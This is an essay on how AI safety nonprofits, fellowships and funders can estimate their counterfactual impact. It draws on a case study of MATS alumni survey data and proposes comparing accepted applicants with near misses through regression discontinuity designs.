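# How AI safety organizations can estimate their own counterfactual contribution to reducing risk

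## What a counterfactual contribution is and why it is hard to observe

AI safety organizations try to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most are nonprofits, though some are government bodies or teams inside AI companies. Training programs recruit people and prepare them for research or policy jobs. Policy groups draft laws and lobby for them. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, and alignment teams look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. Funders pay for much of this work.

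All of them have reason to ask how much difference they make, because a group with a fixed budget has to choose between projects and raise money. As of late 2026, an unusual amount of money may become available. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the price of its November stock market debut.

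Sometimes an organization has to decide whether to keep operating. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that started in 2017, chose to close it in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including that many others now make AI safety grants, which few did when the fund started, and that the managers have other work that feels more impactful. Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning professionals to safety research, closed in 2025 because funders turned it down, mostly without saying why. Its closing notice, *Arkose is Closing*, reports calls with 311 professionals, and 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement. Only 52% gave feedback, so about two-fifths of those called are known to have said this. It is hard to know whether this feedback, which did not persuade funders, should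 have.

### With the organization and without it

An organization's counterfactual contribution is the outcome with the organization minus the outcome without it:

contribution = Y(the organization acts) − Y(the organization does not act)

Y can be anything of interest, such as the number of people doing safety research or the probability of a catastrophe. When Y is a risk, a good result is negative, so people usually flip the sign. Of the two terms, only the first can in principle be observed.

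The second term also has to include what everyone else would have done. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay from the effective altruism movement, gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation puts $1 million into distributing bed nets. If it had put in nothing, the British aid department would have paid $500,000. The foundation's contribution is then $1 million of nets, minus the $500,000 of nets that the department would have bought, plus whatever good the department did with its money instead.

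The same is true of jobs. A graduate of a training program might have found a safety job without it, or the employer might have hired someone equally good. The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that in either case the program has rearranged people without making the field larger.

An organization needs separate estimates of its total and marginal contributions. Its total contribution is how much it reduces risk compared with a world in which it never existed, which is the relevant estimate when deciding whether to close it. Its marginal contribution is how much more it would reduce risk with one more dollar or one more hire. For example, a fellowship might be well worth running for 60 people but gain nothing from admitting 10 more.

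Donors mostly need the marginal figure, and a good total record may be irrelevant to them. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, a 2025 attempt to find good giving opportunities for the crowdfunding platform Manifund, listed 13 nonprofits working on the safety of superintelligent systems, of which only six were publicly seeking donations. Marginal impact is also hard to estimate when results are all-or-nothing. A bill passes or fails, so an extra $10,000 of lobbying may change nothing or may decide the outcome, and an average over the whole budget describes neither case. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) makes a version of this objection to the way effective altruists assess charities.

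"We caused it" and "we were one of the causes" are different claims, but they are easy to confuse in joint work because each participant's counterfactual contribution can equal the whole result. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a donor, Victoria, who hears of effective giving through one organization, finds charities through a second, and gives $1 million. If Victoria or either organization had been absent, the money would not have been given. The essay argues that each of the three therefore has a counterfactual contribution of $1 million. But these contributions should not be added together, because the absence of all three would have reduced donations by $1 million, not $3 million.

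An organization can also help cause an outcome and still have a counterfactual contribution of zero. If two think tanks send a legislator the same clause, and either copy would have been enough to get it adopted, then each one's counterfactual contribution is zero, even though the clause clearly came from them.

A commenter under the essay gave an example in which total good falls when each party maximizes its own counterfactual contribution. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, both can truthfully report a contribution of 15, since neither could have paid for it alone. If they fund separate projects, each reports only 10, but the total is 20 units instead of 15. The essay's author replied that a careful Alice would see that she could gain 5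 units by persuading Bob to split up. The commenter agreed in theory but doubted that real impact reports include this step, which seems a fair doubt. Some evaluators prefer to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a rule that makes the shares add up to the whole.

### From activity to risk

An organization's theory of change is its stated chain of causes from what it does to the result it wants. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (Lewars, 2026) uses the standard terms: activities are what a project does, outputs are what the activities produce, and outcomes are changes in the world. An AI safety group's theory of change has a further step, from outcomes to lower risk.

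Suppose a policy group drafts a bill that would oblige AI companies to report dangerous failures. The drafting is an activity and the finished text is an output. For the work to prevent a catastrophe, a legislator has to introduce the bill, the bill has to pass, companies have to comply in earnest, and a report has to prompt someone to fix a fault that would otherwise have ended in disaster. Give each link a 50% chance, assuming the one before it held, and the chance of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. (For the last link, 50% is generous.)

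If the group is unsure of each figure, and anything from 30% to 70% would be reasonable, the product could be anywhere from 0.8% to 24%, a thirtyfold range. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, since some will cancel. But the errors are often related. For example, a wrong idea of how companies treat reporting rules would distort the last two links together. The drafters' contribution is the 6% minus the chance that the same thing would have happened without them. If some other group would have had a 3% chance of achieving it, the drafters have added 3 percentage points.

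Organizations cannot observe their final effect on risk, so they measure an earlier result as a proxy. Common proxies include jobs taken, papers published and laws passed. The forecasting firm FutureSearch used a single proxy in its study of AI safety proposals, which was whether a named outside actor would rely on a project's work to take a publicly documented action that required real commitment by the end of 2028. For the campaign group ControlAI, that action was a sitting parliamentarian signing a public campaign statement. FutureSearch acknowledges that uptake is not the same as impact.

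Proxies closer to an organization's activities are easier to count but give weaker evidence of its impact. Lewars, who advises large donors, describes a grantee that reported 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, it said that only four had been even partly implemented. The discussion under the article includes a worse case, in which an organization reported that someone it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI safety decision for the US National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite. A proxy can also become less reliable once people start to aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

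### Three obstacles

Medical researchers can estimate a treatment's effect by giving it to some patients and not others, but an AI safety organization can't compare histories with and without its work. As Nuno Sempere (2026) puts it in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, "we can't boot up different possible worlds". We observe only one history, in which an existential catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Suppose an organization's work raises the probability of getting through this century without such a catastrophe from 90% to 91%, which would be an enormous achievement. Someone looking back from 2100 on a safe century would learn almost nothing about whether the work mattered, because a safe century was nearly as likely without it.

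Proxies can only partly make up for the lack of direct observation. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, wrote in the discussion under Thomas-Walters's article that near-term proxies for risk reduction "might be highly misleading". He noted that people in the field still seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings, has been good or bad for safety. Where such disagreement exists, it is unclear even whether a contribution reduced or increased risk.

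The second obstacle is that many organizations respond to the same event. According to the charity adviser Founders Pledge, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, dozens of AI safety and governance organizations each tracked the event and prepared their own response, which duplicated effort and produced contradictory public messages. If a government had changed course in those weeks, it would have been very hard to tell which organization had caused the change. Policy groups also have a reason not to investigate their own influence, or at least not to publicize it. Lewars passes on a warning from the think tank Future Matters that publicly claiming credit can ruin an organization's most important relationships.

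Outsiders also usually lack evidence that a training program has, such as whom it rejected, how it scored them and which alumni never answered its survey. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programs and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part, and only two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had made several detailed investigations of MATS but never released them. ML4Good, another training program, had used its impact assessment in a funding application but published it only after the audit prompted it to.

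These organizations also have a stake in the answer. They often estimate their effect in the same document they use to raise money, which can bias the estimate even if nobody lies. In *What I didn’t expect about being a funder*, a grantmaker describes cutting the goals in 95% of proposals by at least half before judging their value, and hearing grantees' bad news through informal channels rather than from the grantees. The grantmaker also says it is exceptionally rare for a nonprofit to shut down because its work wasn't effective enough. One example is the Maternal Health Initiative, which had three employees and closed after its founders came to believe that their program brought little benefit.

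According to Lewars, Future Matters found that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Those 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies.

### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

GiveWell is a nonprofit that recommends charities, mainly in global health, based on field trials and published cost-effectiveness models. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety. Trazzi wanted estimates, however rough, such as "$10 million to this group would cut extinction risk by 0.01–0.1%".

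Michael Dickens answered that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigor. Someone could make a rough estimate, but they would have to make up uncertain inputs, readers would dispute those inputs, and changing them would overturn the result. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that estimates in this field become outdated quickly. A research area can fall out of favor within a few years, and a group with ties to one political party can lose most of its value after an election, whereas GiveWell can rely on a study that took eight years. Zabel also thought that few small and mid-sized donors would act on the estimates, and that comparisons with global health raise hard philosophical questions, such as how much weight to give people who do not yet exist.

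Austin Chen of Manifund gave reasons that were more social than methodological. He said that the field is small, impressions spread by word of mouth, and publishing criticism of colleagues requires being able to withstand hostility. Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had little to gain from publishing their analyses, he added, because they would get their funding anyway. A Longview adviser confirmed in the same thread that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, so some of these numbers exist, but outsiders cannot check them.

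Dickens nonetheless thought rough estimates were underrated, and linked in the thread to a model of the value of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare, warning that its inputs were "extremely made-up". Within three hours Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the real cost had been roughly $30,000, about a tenth of what the model assumed. That error would have gone uncorrected if the model had stayed private. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed stating a worldview and then estimating only what an extra million dollars would do if that worldview is right. This seems the best answer to the complaint about disputed inputs, because readers can see which assumptions the estimate depends on.

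By April 2026 Manifund had published only one such analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and was not preparing any others. That month *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of funding opportunities with ratings. Zabel's point about the lack of donors is now somewhat weaker. Pollard describes newly rich Anthropic employees as potential donors, though many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

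Sempere, who had published rough evaluations of such organizations in 2021, has graded ten strategies an evaluator could try. SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned the work some years ago to help set a minimum standard for grants to reduce existential risk, and Sempere posted it publicly in July 2026.

| Strategy | What it involves | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Trying a project in some worlds and not in others | Impossible | No |
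| Shapley values | Comparing worlds with every combination of contributors | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Finding cases that chance has already separated | Unlikely | No |
| Direct reduction in risk | Estimating each step from project to lower risk | With effort | Maybe |
| Relative values | Asking people how much they value one project against another | Yes | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Counting papers, insights or policy contacts, adjusted for quality | Yes | Yes |
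| Sanity checks and thresholds | Asking whether a project is clearly above or below a bar | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Matching what another fund would support | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Relying on a grantmaker's judgment | Yes | In moderation |
| Impact rubric | Adding up scores on a checklist | Yes | No |

The verdict of "impossible" applies to trials that measure effects on risk itself. A trial on a more immediate outcome, such as whether lobbying gets laws passed, is conceivable, but Sempere thinks most projects offer too few cases. Evaluators can estimate risk directly, but only by departing from ordinary scientific practice. They multiply estimates based on personal beliefs, and the result may not convince anyone else or, in the end, even the evaluators themselves. Rubrics do badly because a project that scores twice as high on a checklist isn't necessarily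 twice as valuable.

Intermediate outputs are the best option, but Sempere admits that they are hard to compare across different kinds of work. Counting research papers works for comparing two groups that both write papers. If one group writes papers and another briefs legislators, someone has to decide how many papers a briefing is worth, which is the relative-value problem again.

The low grade for natural experiments looks too harsh for at least one kind of organization. Sempere's own text suggests comparing fellows just above a program's acceptance bar with applicants just below it, and pooling several cohorts for a large enough sample. Thomas-Walters found that the programs in the audit already score applicants and keep their contact details.

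## MATS: asking alumni what would have happened without the program

MATS is a nonprofit that runs a 12-week research fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows work on a project in AI alignment, security or governance under a mentor from an organization such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. For the session starting in January 2027, MATS is offering a stipend of $6,400 a month, a computing budget, housing, meals and travel. MATS reports that it had 446 fellows in its first four years.

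In September 2024, MATS published an analysis of what alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, had gone on to do. It had asked them, among other things, what would have happened without MATS. Asking participants takes the least effort of any way to estimate a counterfactual, and every program in Thomas-Walters's audit that mentions a counterfactual estimates it this way.

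### What the alumni reported

Seventy-two alumni answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or 56 people.

The main counterfactual result comes from a question about publications. Of those who answered it, 78% thought that without the program theirs would "possibly" or "probably" never have appeared. MATS did not say how many people answered this question, but it can't be all 72 respondents, because only 68% of them (49 people) had published any alignment research during or since the program. If all 49 answered, 38 of them gave this response. Another 10% (five people) said that MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% (seven) said one to six months, and 8% (four)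 said that it made the publication much better. These shares add up to more than 100%, so people could presumably choose several answers. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts a lot of alignment research, so many of these 38 publications may not be formal papers.

About 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round, and only 8% of alumni said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. These results don't show what would have happened without MATS, because a program can help someone get a job they would have got anyway. MATS did not report how many alumni thought they would have failed without it.

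The boldest claims came from founders of organizations. One wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A founder of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, found the influence of MATS very hard to judge. The founder wrote that something like the Timaeus research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but "we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

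If the Apollo claim is right, it could easily matter more than everything else in the survey. It is also better evidence than most of the answers, since a founder knows how the team came together. But the founder is less well placed to judge whether another group would have done Apollo's work. The Timaeus answer is more careful because it describes the world without MATS. However, "we" may mean the founders, in which case the extra year is Timaeus's contribution, and MATS can claim only part of it.

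### Biases in the answers

If the 72 people who answered are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni and about 85 did not answer. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. A simple check is to recalculate the result assuming that none of the 85 had the outcome in question, and then assuming that half of them did.

| Outcome | Among respondents | Among all alumni, if no non-respondents had it | Among all alumni, if half of non-respondents had it |
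|---|---|---|---|
| Working on alignment | 78% (56 of 72) | 36% | 63% |
| Published something that possibly or probably depended on MATS | 53% (38 of 72) | 24% | 51% |

The pessimistic estimate for jobs, 36%, looks too low. In a comment under the analysis, MATS said it was separately looking up where every alumnus worked, since the survey was incomplete and the information is usually public. MATS later reported in a recruitment post that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. That figure covers more cohorts and a broader category of work, and the post doesn't explain the method, but 80% would be unlikely if the true figure were anywhere near 36%.

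Alumni who were slow to answer may have differed from the rest. Only one of the 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful, but two more alumni from the same programs reported such work in September 2024, too late for MATS to include them in the statistics. Two people are far too few to conclude much from. Looking up alumni's public profiles can't correct the second row of the table, because profiles don't show which papers alumni would have written without MATS.

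Gratitude is another problem, because MATS gave these people money, a mentor and in many cases their first contacts in the field before asking them whether it had mattered. One called the program the most significant event of their life, apart from reading a well-known series of essays. Some alumni also still want something from the program. When asked about negative effects, one worried that having attended once might hurt their chances of getting in again.

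To its credit, MATS asked about negative effects and published the answers. One alumnus said the experience had been slightly negative overall and had slowed their involvement in the field. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that this was a change for the better.

Pooling "possibly" with "probably" hides most of the information in the main result. Suppose "probably" means a 75% chance that the publication depended on MATS, "possibly" means 25%, and each person counts for one publication. If all 38 people said "probably", MATS was responsible for about 28 of the 49 publications, in expectation. If they all said "possibly", it was responsible for about nine. The survey offered them as separate answers, so MATS must have the split and could easily publish it.

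Even alumni who felt no gratitude to MATS would struggle to say what would have happened without it, because they never saw that alternative. One alumnus who had organized two conferences said that probably neither would have happened without MATS, that MATS sped them up by less than six months, and that it sped them up by more than six months. These answers may refer to different conferences or reflect different guesses about the alternative. Either way, it isn't clear what number an evaluator should record.

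### Would they have entered the field anyway?

MATS rejects most of its applicants, so its alumni would probably have done better than average without it (a selection effect). Suppose a program admits 100 people and 80 of them later work in AI safety. If 60 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the program has added 20 people to the field, although its placement rate is 80%.

MATS found that 30% of the alumni would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the analysis, because people keen enough to do research unpaid are also the most likely to have entered the field without MATS.

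This finding is weaker evidence than it looks. MATS also provides housing, meals and a mentor, and people might attend unpaid because they could not get these elsewhere.

At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. Their answers are more informative because they had little reason yet to feel grateful to the program. About 24% said they would be doing alignment research alone, 13% said they would be doing it with a mentor, and 21% said they would be doing something else at a technology company. So perhaps a third expected to be doing alignment research anyway. The answers cover only one winter, and some of the other scholars might have entered the field a year or two later.

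Without MATS, one of those scholars would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar program, and would have gone back to a PhD only if Astra didn't exist either. For this person, MATS contributed only what it added beyond what Astra would have. When several programs recruit from the same pool, each can have a small counterfactual contribution even if all of them together have a large one.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has argued that the realistic alternative to the program is weak. Kidd thinks the right comparison is with junior researchers who apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. Kidd adds that many rejected applicants are very proficient, that some have already done safety research, and that they can't find better options. If so, admission matters a great deal. But this is an impression, which a program could test by following up with the people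 it turned down.

### Would someone as good have taken the job?

Even if an alumnus would never have entered the field without MATS, their employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. Surveys of alumni can't measure this displacement, because alumni rarely know who else applied. In the example above, if equally good candidates would have filled 15 of the 20 additional people's jobs, the net gain is five people, unless the displaced candidates found other useful work.

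In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a field with many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. This suggests that if a MATS graduate hadn't taken a junior job, another capable junior researcher would probably have filled it.

However, the same shortage makes employers extremely selective, because they can't spare anyone to manage a bad hire. Some jobs may therefore stay empty until a trusted colleague, such as a MATS mentor, can vouch for a candidate. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews and did not count how often jobs stay empty, so the size of this effect is unknown.

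Alumni who start organizations create jobs instead of competing for them. MATS says 10% of those who graduated before 2025 co-founded safety or security start-ups that are still active. But start-ups need money and experienced staff, some of which would have gone to other safety work.

When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 mentors, 74% said that mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing. These mentors are some of the most experienced researchers in the field, so an estimate of MATS's contribution should subtract the research they would have done instead of mentoring.

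### Speeding people up and screening them

In 2026 Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety work sooner, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Kidd also argued that these people would take a full-time safety job if they could get one, since it would pay more and be more prestigious. That is a reasonable argument that MATS was their best option at the time, but it doesn't establish how much better it was than the next one, or how long they would have had to wait for a job.

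A program that gets someone into the field sooner has a bring-forward effect. If an alumnus would have started a year later without MATS, then MATS has added one year of work, and claiming credit for a whole 20-year career would overstate its contribution twentyfold. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. If only the next four years of safety work matter, claiming credit for all four would overstate the contribution fourfold.

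The survey gives a rough minimum for how much sooner alumni published because of MATS. Using the lowest value in each range, five people gained six months and seven gained one month, for a total of 37 months. That averages less than a month for each of the 49 people who had published. The true figure is higher, because these are minimums and exclude publications that would never have appeared without MATS. MATS published no equivalent figure for the time alumni took to get their first safety job, which would be a better test of Kidd's claim.

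A selective program can also screen candidates for employers. The employers MATS interviewed put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on an endorsement from someone they trust, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work for months. Selecting good people is therefore useful to employers, even though it biases estimates of how much the training helped. Some employers suggested four-week trials used only for hiring, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. If screening is most of what MATS contributes, the shorter format might well be a better use of money.

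### Better ways to ask, and an alternative to asking

Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. The new analysis could improve on the old one with little extra work by giving every denominator and reporting "possibly" and "probably" separately. Asking applicants about their plans before they know whether they are accepted, and later checking what they did, would also reduce the influence of gratitude and hindsight.

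With enough data, evaluators can avoid asking participants what would have happened without the program. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) studied American job-training programs using tax records covering all US adults from 1999 to 2025. They trained machine learning models to predict what each participant would have earned without the program, based on work history, demographics and where the person lived. The resulting estimates closely matched those from 37 randomized trials, with typical errors about as large as the trials' own.

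MATS could not copy this directly, because it has hundreds of alumni rather than millions of records, and earnings are a poor measure of whether someone is reducing risk. It could still use public career histories for a rough version, finding people whose degrees, jobs and publications were similar to those of alumni before the program and counting how many now work in AI safety. It would be hard to account for motivation, which rarely appears on a résumé and probably has a large effect on who enters the field. Chetty and colleagues also found that the programs that placed the most people in jobs in their target sector produced the largest gains in earnings. This is some reason to take placement rates seriously as a proxy for a program's effect, at least in ordinary job training.

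Comparing alumni with similar people would still miss displacement, because the person who would otherwise have got the job might be in neither group. To detect displacement, Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers after each hire who the other finalists were and how they would have filled the job without the person they chose.

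## Fellowship programs: comparing accepted applicants with near misses

A selective program already knows who nearly got in. It can check what those people are doing a year or two later to estimate what its fellows would have done without the program, instead of asking the fellows to guess. Like the fellows, near misses were motivated enough to apply.

### The audit

Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programs and found no published comparison of accepted applicants with near misses. Thomas-Walters, who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs, used AI to find each program's published results and then checked every figure against the live page.

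| What the program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

These counts cover only public material, so they would miss a good private analysis. The second row matters because "working in AI safety" can be defined in many ways, and a program that chooses its definition after seeing the results can choose a flattering one. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure is based on. LASR Labs, a research program, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.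 The Talos Fellowship gives its figure of 70% (58 of 83) only in an appeal for donations.

Thomas-Walters thought that the best-funded programs shared the least. BlueDot has raised $35 million, whereas AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that AI Safety Camp probably did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded groups had little incentive to do the same. Kidd added that MATS has the most money of all these programs and tries to share a lot of data. MATS is a large exception among only 17 programs, so the pattern is weak.

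### From application scores to an estimate

Thomas-Walters proposed that programs use a regression discontinuity. Suppose a program scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who gets at least 70. Someone who got 71 and attended was probably no better an applicant than someone who got 69 and was rejected, since a different reader could easily have reversed their scores.

The evaluator first chooses an outcome. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure, because anyone can look these up without a survey. The evaluator then fits one line relating score to outcome for applicants below the cutoff and another for those above it. The gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect. For example, if the cutoff is a score of 70, and at that score the lower line is at 50% and the upper line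 is at 65%, the estimate is that the program raised the chance of safety work by 15 percentage points for applicants near the cutoff.

In symbols, with S for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for the outcome (1 for someone in safety work, 0 for anyone else):

effect at the cutoff = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. The lines account for stronger applicants' tendency to do better with or without the program. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would count that difference as part of the program's effect.

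Some applicants above the cutoff decline their place, and some below it get in. The evaluator can allow for this by dividing the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in attendance. If 70% of applicants just above the cutoff attend and 10% of those just below it do, attendance jumps by 60 percentage points. A 9-point jump in the share doing safety work would then mean that attending raised the chance of doing such work by 9 ÷ 0.6, or 15 points.

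The method fails if anyone can push particular applicants over the cutoff. A reviewer who raises a friend's score from 69 to 70, for example, makes the groups on either side less comparable. Evaluators check for this by looking for an unusual cluster of applicants just above the cutoff, and by comparing the two groups on things the program could not have affected, such as earlier degrees. The method also requires that nothing else that affects careers changes at the cutoff. Evaluators have to search equally hard for people in both groups, because fellows are easier to find and more likely to answer the program's emails.

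Some evidence suggests that applicants with similar scores are hard to tell apart. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and rated them again later. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and the two strongest performers had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". When MATS analyzed its own selection data in May 2026, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Those figures cover only accepted applicants, so applications are probably more informative across the whole pool.

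Programs can't share old scores without a new basis for using them, because applicants supplied their data for an admission decision. Thomas-Walters advises programs to ask for fresh consent or document a legal justification, and to remove names before the analysis. For future rounds, a checkbox on the application form would be enough to get consent.

### How many people a comparison needs

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose 50% of near misses end up in safety work, and the program raises this to 65% for fellows. Researchers usually want at least 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

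n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no outcomes vary by chance, and the last is the square of the effect. A slightly more careful formula gives about 170 people per group. If the effect were half as large, the study would need about 690 per group.

LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, the training program ARENA takes 30, and MATS now takes about 120. A comparison of 12 fellows with 12 near misses would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the program raised the share of people working in safety from 50% to 100%. To detect a 15-percentage-point effect, LASR would need more than ten cohorts, ARENA six, and MATS two.

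A discontinuity design needs many more people because it estimates the outcome at the end of each fitted line, where the line is least certain. If scores are spread evenly and straight lines fit well, the variance there is four times that of a simple average, so the study needs four times as many people, or about 680 on each side of the cutoff. If crossing the cutoff changes the attendance rate by only 60 percentage points instead of 100, the jump in outcomes is smaller and the study needs about 1,900 people on each side. MATS had only 446 fellows in its first four years.

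Pooling applicants across programs could produce these numbers. Weronika Żurek, whose review of talent shortages Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programs in 2026. An evaluator could measure each applicant's distance from their own program's cutoff and analyze all the applicants together. The result would be an average over quite different programs, which could hide the difference between a good program and a useless one.

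SPAR, a part-time remote research program, might have enough applicants to make this comparison on its own. Kairos, which runs it, expects to accept well over 500 people in a single round. In what it called a "shallow retrospective", Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time safety jobs after its programs. It could use its rejected applicants to estimate how many of the 80 would have taken such jobs anyway. But a part-time program may have only a small effect, which would take more applicants to detect.

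A small program can still compare its fellows with its near misses directly, without fitting lines to the data. Fellows had somewhat higher application scores, so the comparison will usually make the program look more effective than it is. If fellows do no better than near misses even with that advantage, the program may not be helping them much.

### What happened when other fields tried this

The closest parallel to a research fellowship is a Dutch grant for people who have recently finished a PhD. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the lowest-ranked winners of this grant with the highest-ranked losers. The cutoff was sharp because every winner had a higher score than every loser. Over the next eight years, the winners received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the original grant. About 26% of the winners went on to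 receive a particular mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers, and 28% became full professors, compared with 19%.

Winning the grant had no detectable effect on publications or citations, although the grant looks very successful when judged by its effect on careers. An AI safety fellowship might likewise help its fellows get jobs without producing more or better research. The outcome Thomas-Walters suggests would not reveal this, so the secondary measure is important.

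Losing also seems to have made people less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Only 40% of the narrow losers applied, compared with 59% of the narrow winners, though the losers were no more likely to have left academia or the country. Simple arithmetic with these figures suggests that the difference in application rates accounts for 5 to 8 points of the 16-point gap between the groups. Bol and colleagues attribute the losers' lower application rate to discouragement and a lack of resources. If rejection from a fellowship puts people off AI safety, near misses will do worse than they would have done if the fellowship had not existed, and the comparison will overstate the program's contribution.

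A British study came to similar conclusions without using a cutoff. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of Medical Research Council grants with applicants who lost at the final stage, weighting the two groups to match on age, earlier funding, publications and several other traits. Winners later brought in more research income. Overall, they did not publish more or gain more citations, though women who won did gain citations. AI safety programs without usable scores could use the same weighting method.

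AI safety organizations should keep near misses who joined another fellowship in the comparison group, because leaving them out would make any program look better than it is. Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. That makes sense for estimating the effect of having an award rather than none, but it removes people who show what good applicants do when one funder rejects them.

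*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) studied Start-Up Chile, a government program that gives young companies money and office space. Outside judges scored 3,258 applicants over seven cohorts, and usually about the top 100 in each cohort qualified. After adjusting for differences such as the founder's age and earlier fundraising, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than rejected applicants to raise money afterward. Comparisons of applicants just above and below the cutoff showed no clear advantage. The estimates varied in size and sign, and none was statistically significant.

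The study could easily have missed a useful effect, so it doesn't show that the program only picked companies that would have succeeded anyway. Scoring above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by just 16.6 percentage points, since some companies declined and officials favored certain kinds of applicants. With a jump that small, the study needed a sample about 36 times as large as it would have if the cutoff had fully determined who took part.

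Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee got a clearer result from a second competition inside the program, for places in a school that offered coaching and contacts. Scoring at least 3.6 for a pitch raised a company's chance of getting in by 51.9 percentage points. For companies near that score, the school increased the probability of raising money by 21 percentage points and roughly doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. These results are fragile because only 276 companies competed and 59 got in. The fundraising result had a p-value of 0.074, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and removing one influential company raised it to 0.115.

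The Chilean study also shows why looking applicants up is better than surveying them. A survey of all applicants got a 9% response rate, while a later survey of participants got 72.4%. The main results therefore came from sites such as LinkedIn and from a database of company news.

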